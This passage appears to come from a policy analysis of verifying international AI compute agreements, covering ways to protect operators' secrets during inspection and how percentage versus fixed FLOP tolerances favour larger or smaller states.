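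Often the verifier can protect secrets without accepting a larger error. For usage data, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could delete records after a few days, or store only a random sample that the verifier chooses from the records' hashes. For meters and other devices, they suggest that, as in nuclear inspections, inspectors would read the devices on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could open a random sample of them to check for unauthorized functions. If a state rejects these options too, the verifier has more reason to doubt that secrecy is the state's real concern.

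Even identical terms can favor one side. Under the same percentage tolerance, a state with 20 sites like Site A could hide up to ten times as much computing as a state with two. A fixed tolerance in FLOP would let both hide up to the same amount, but the larger state would need measurements up to ten times as accurate as the smaller state's to avoid constant false alarms. The larger state would therefore probably argue for a percentage, and the smaller one for a fixed amount.
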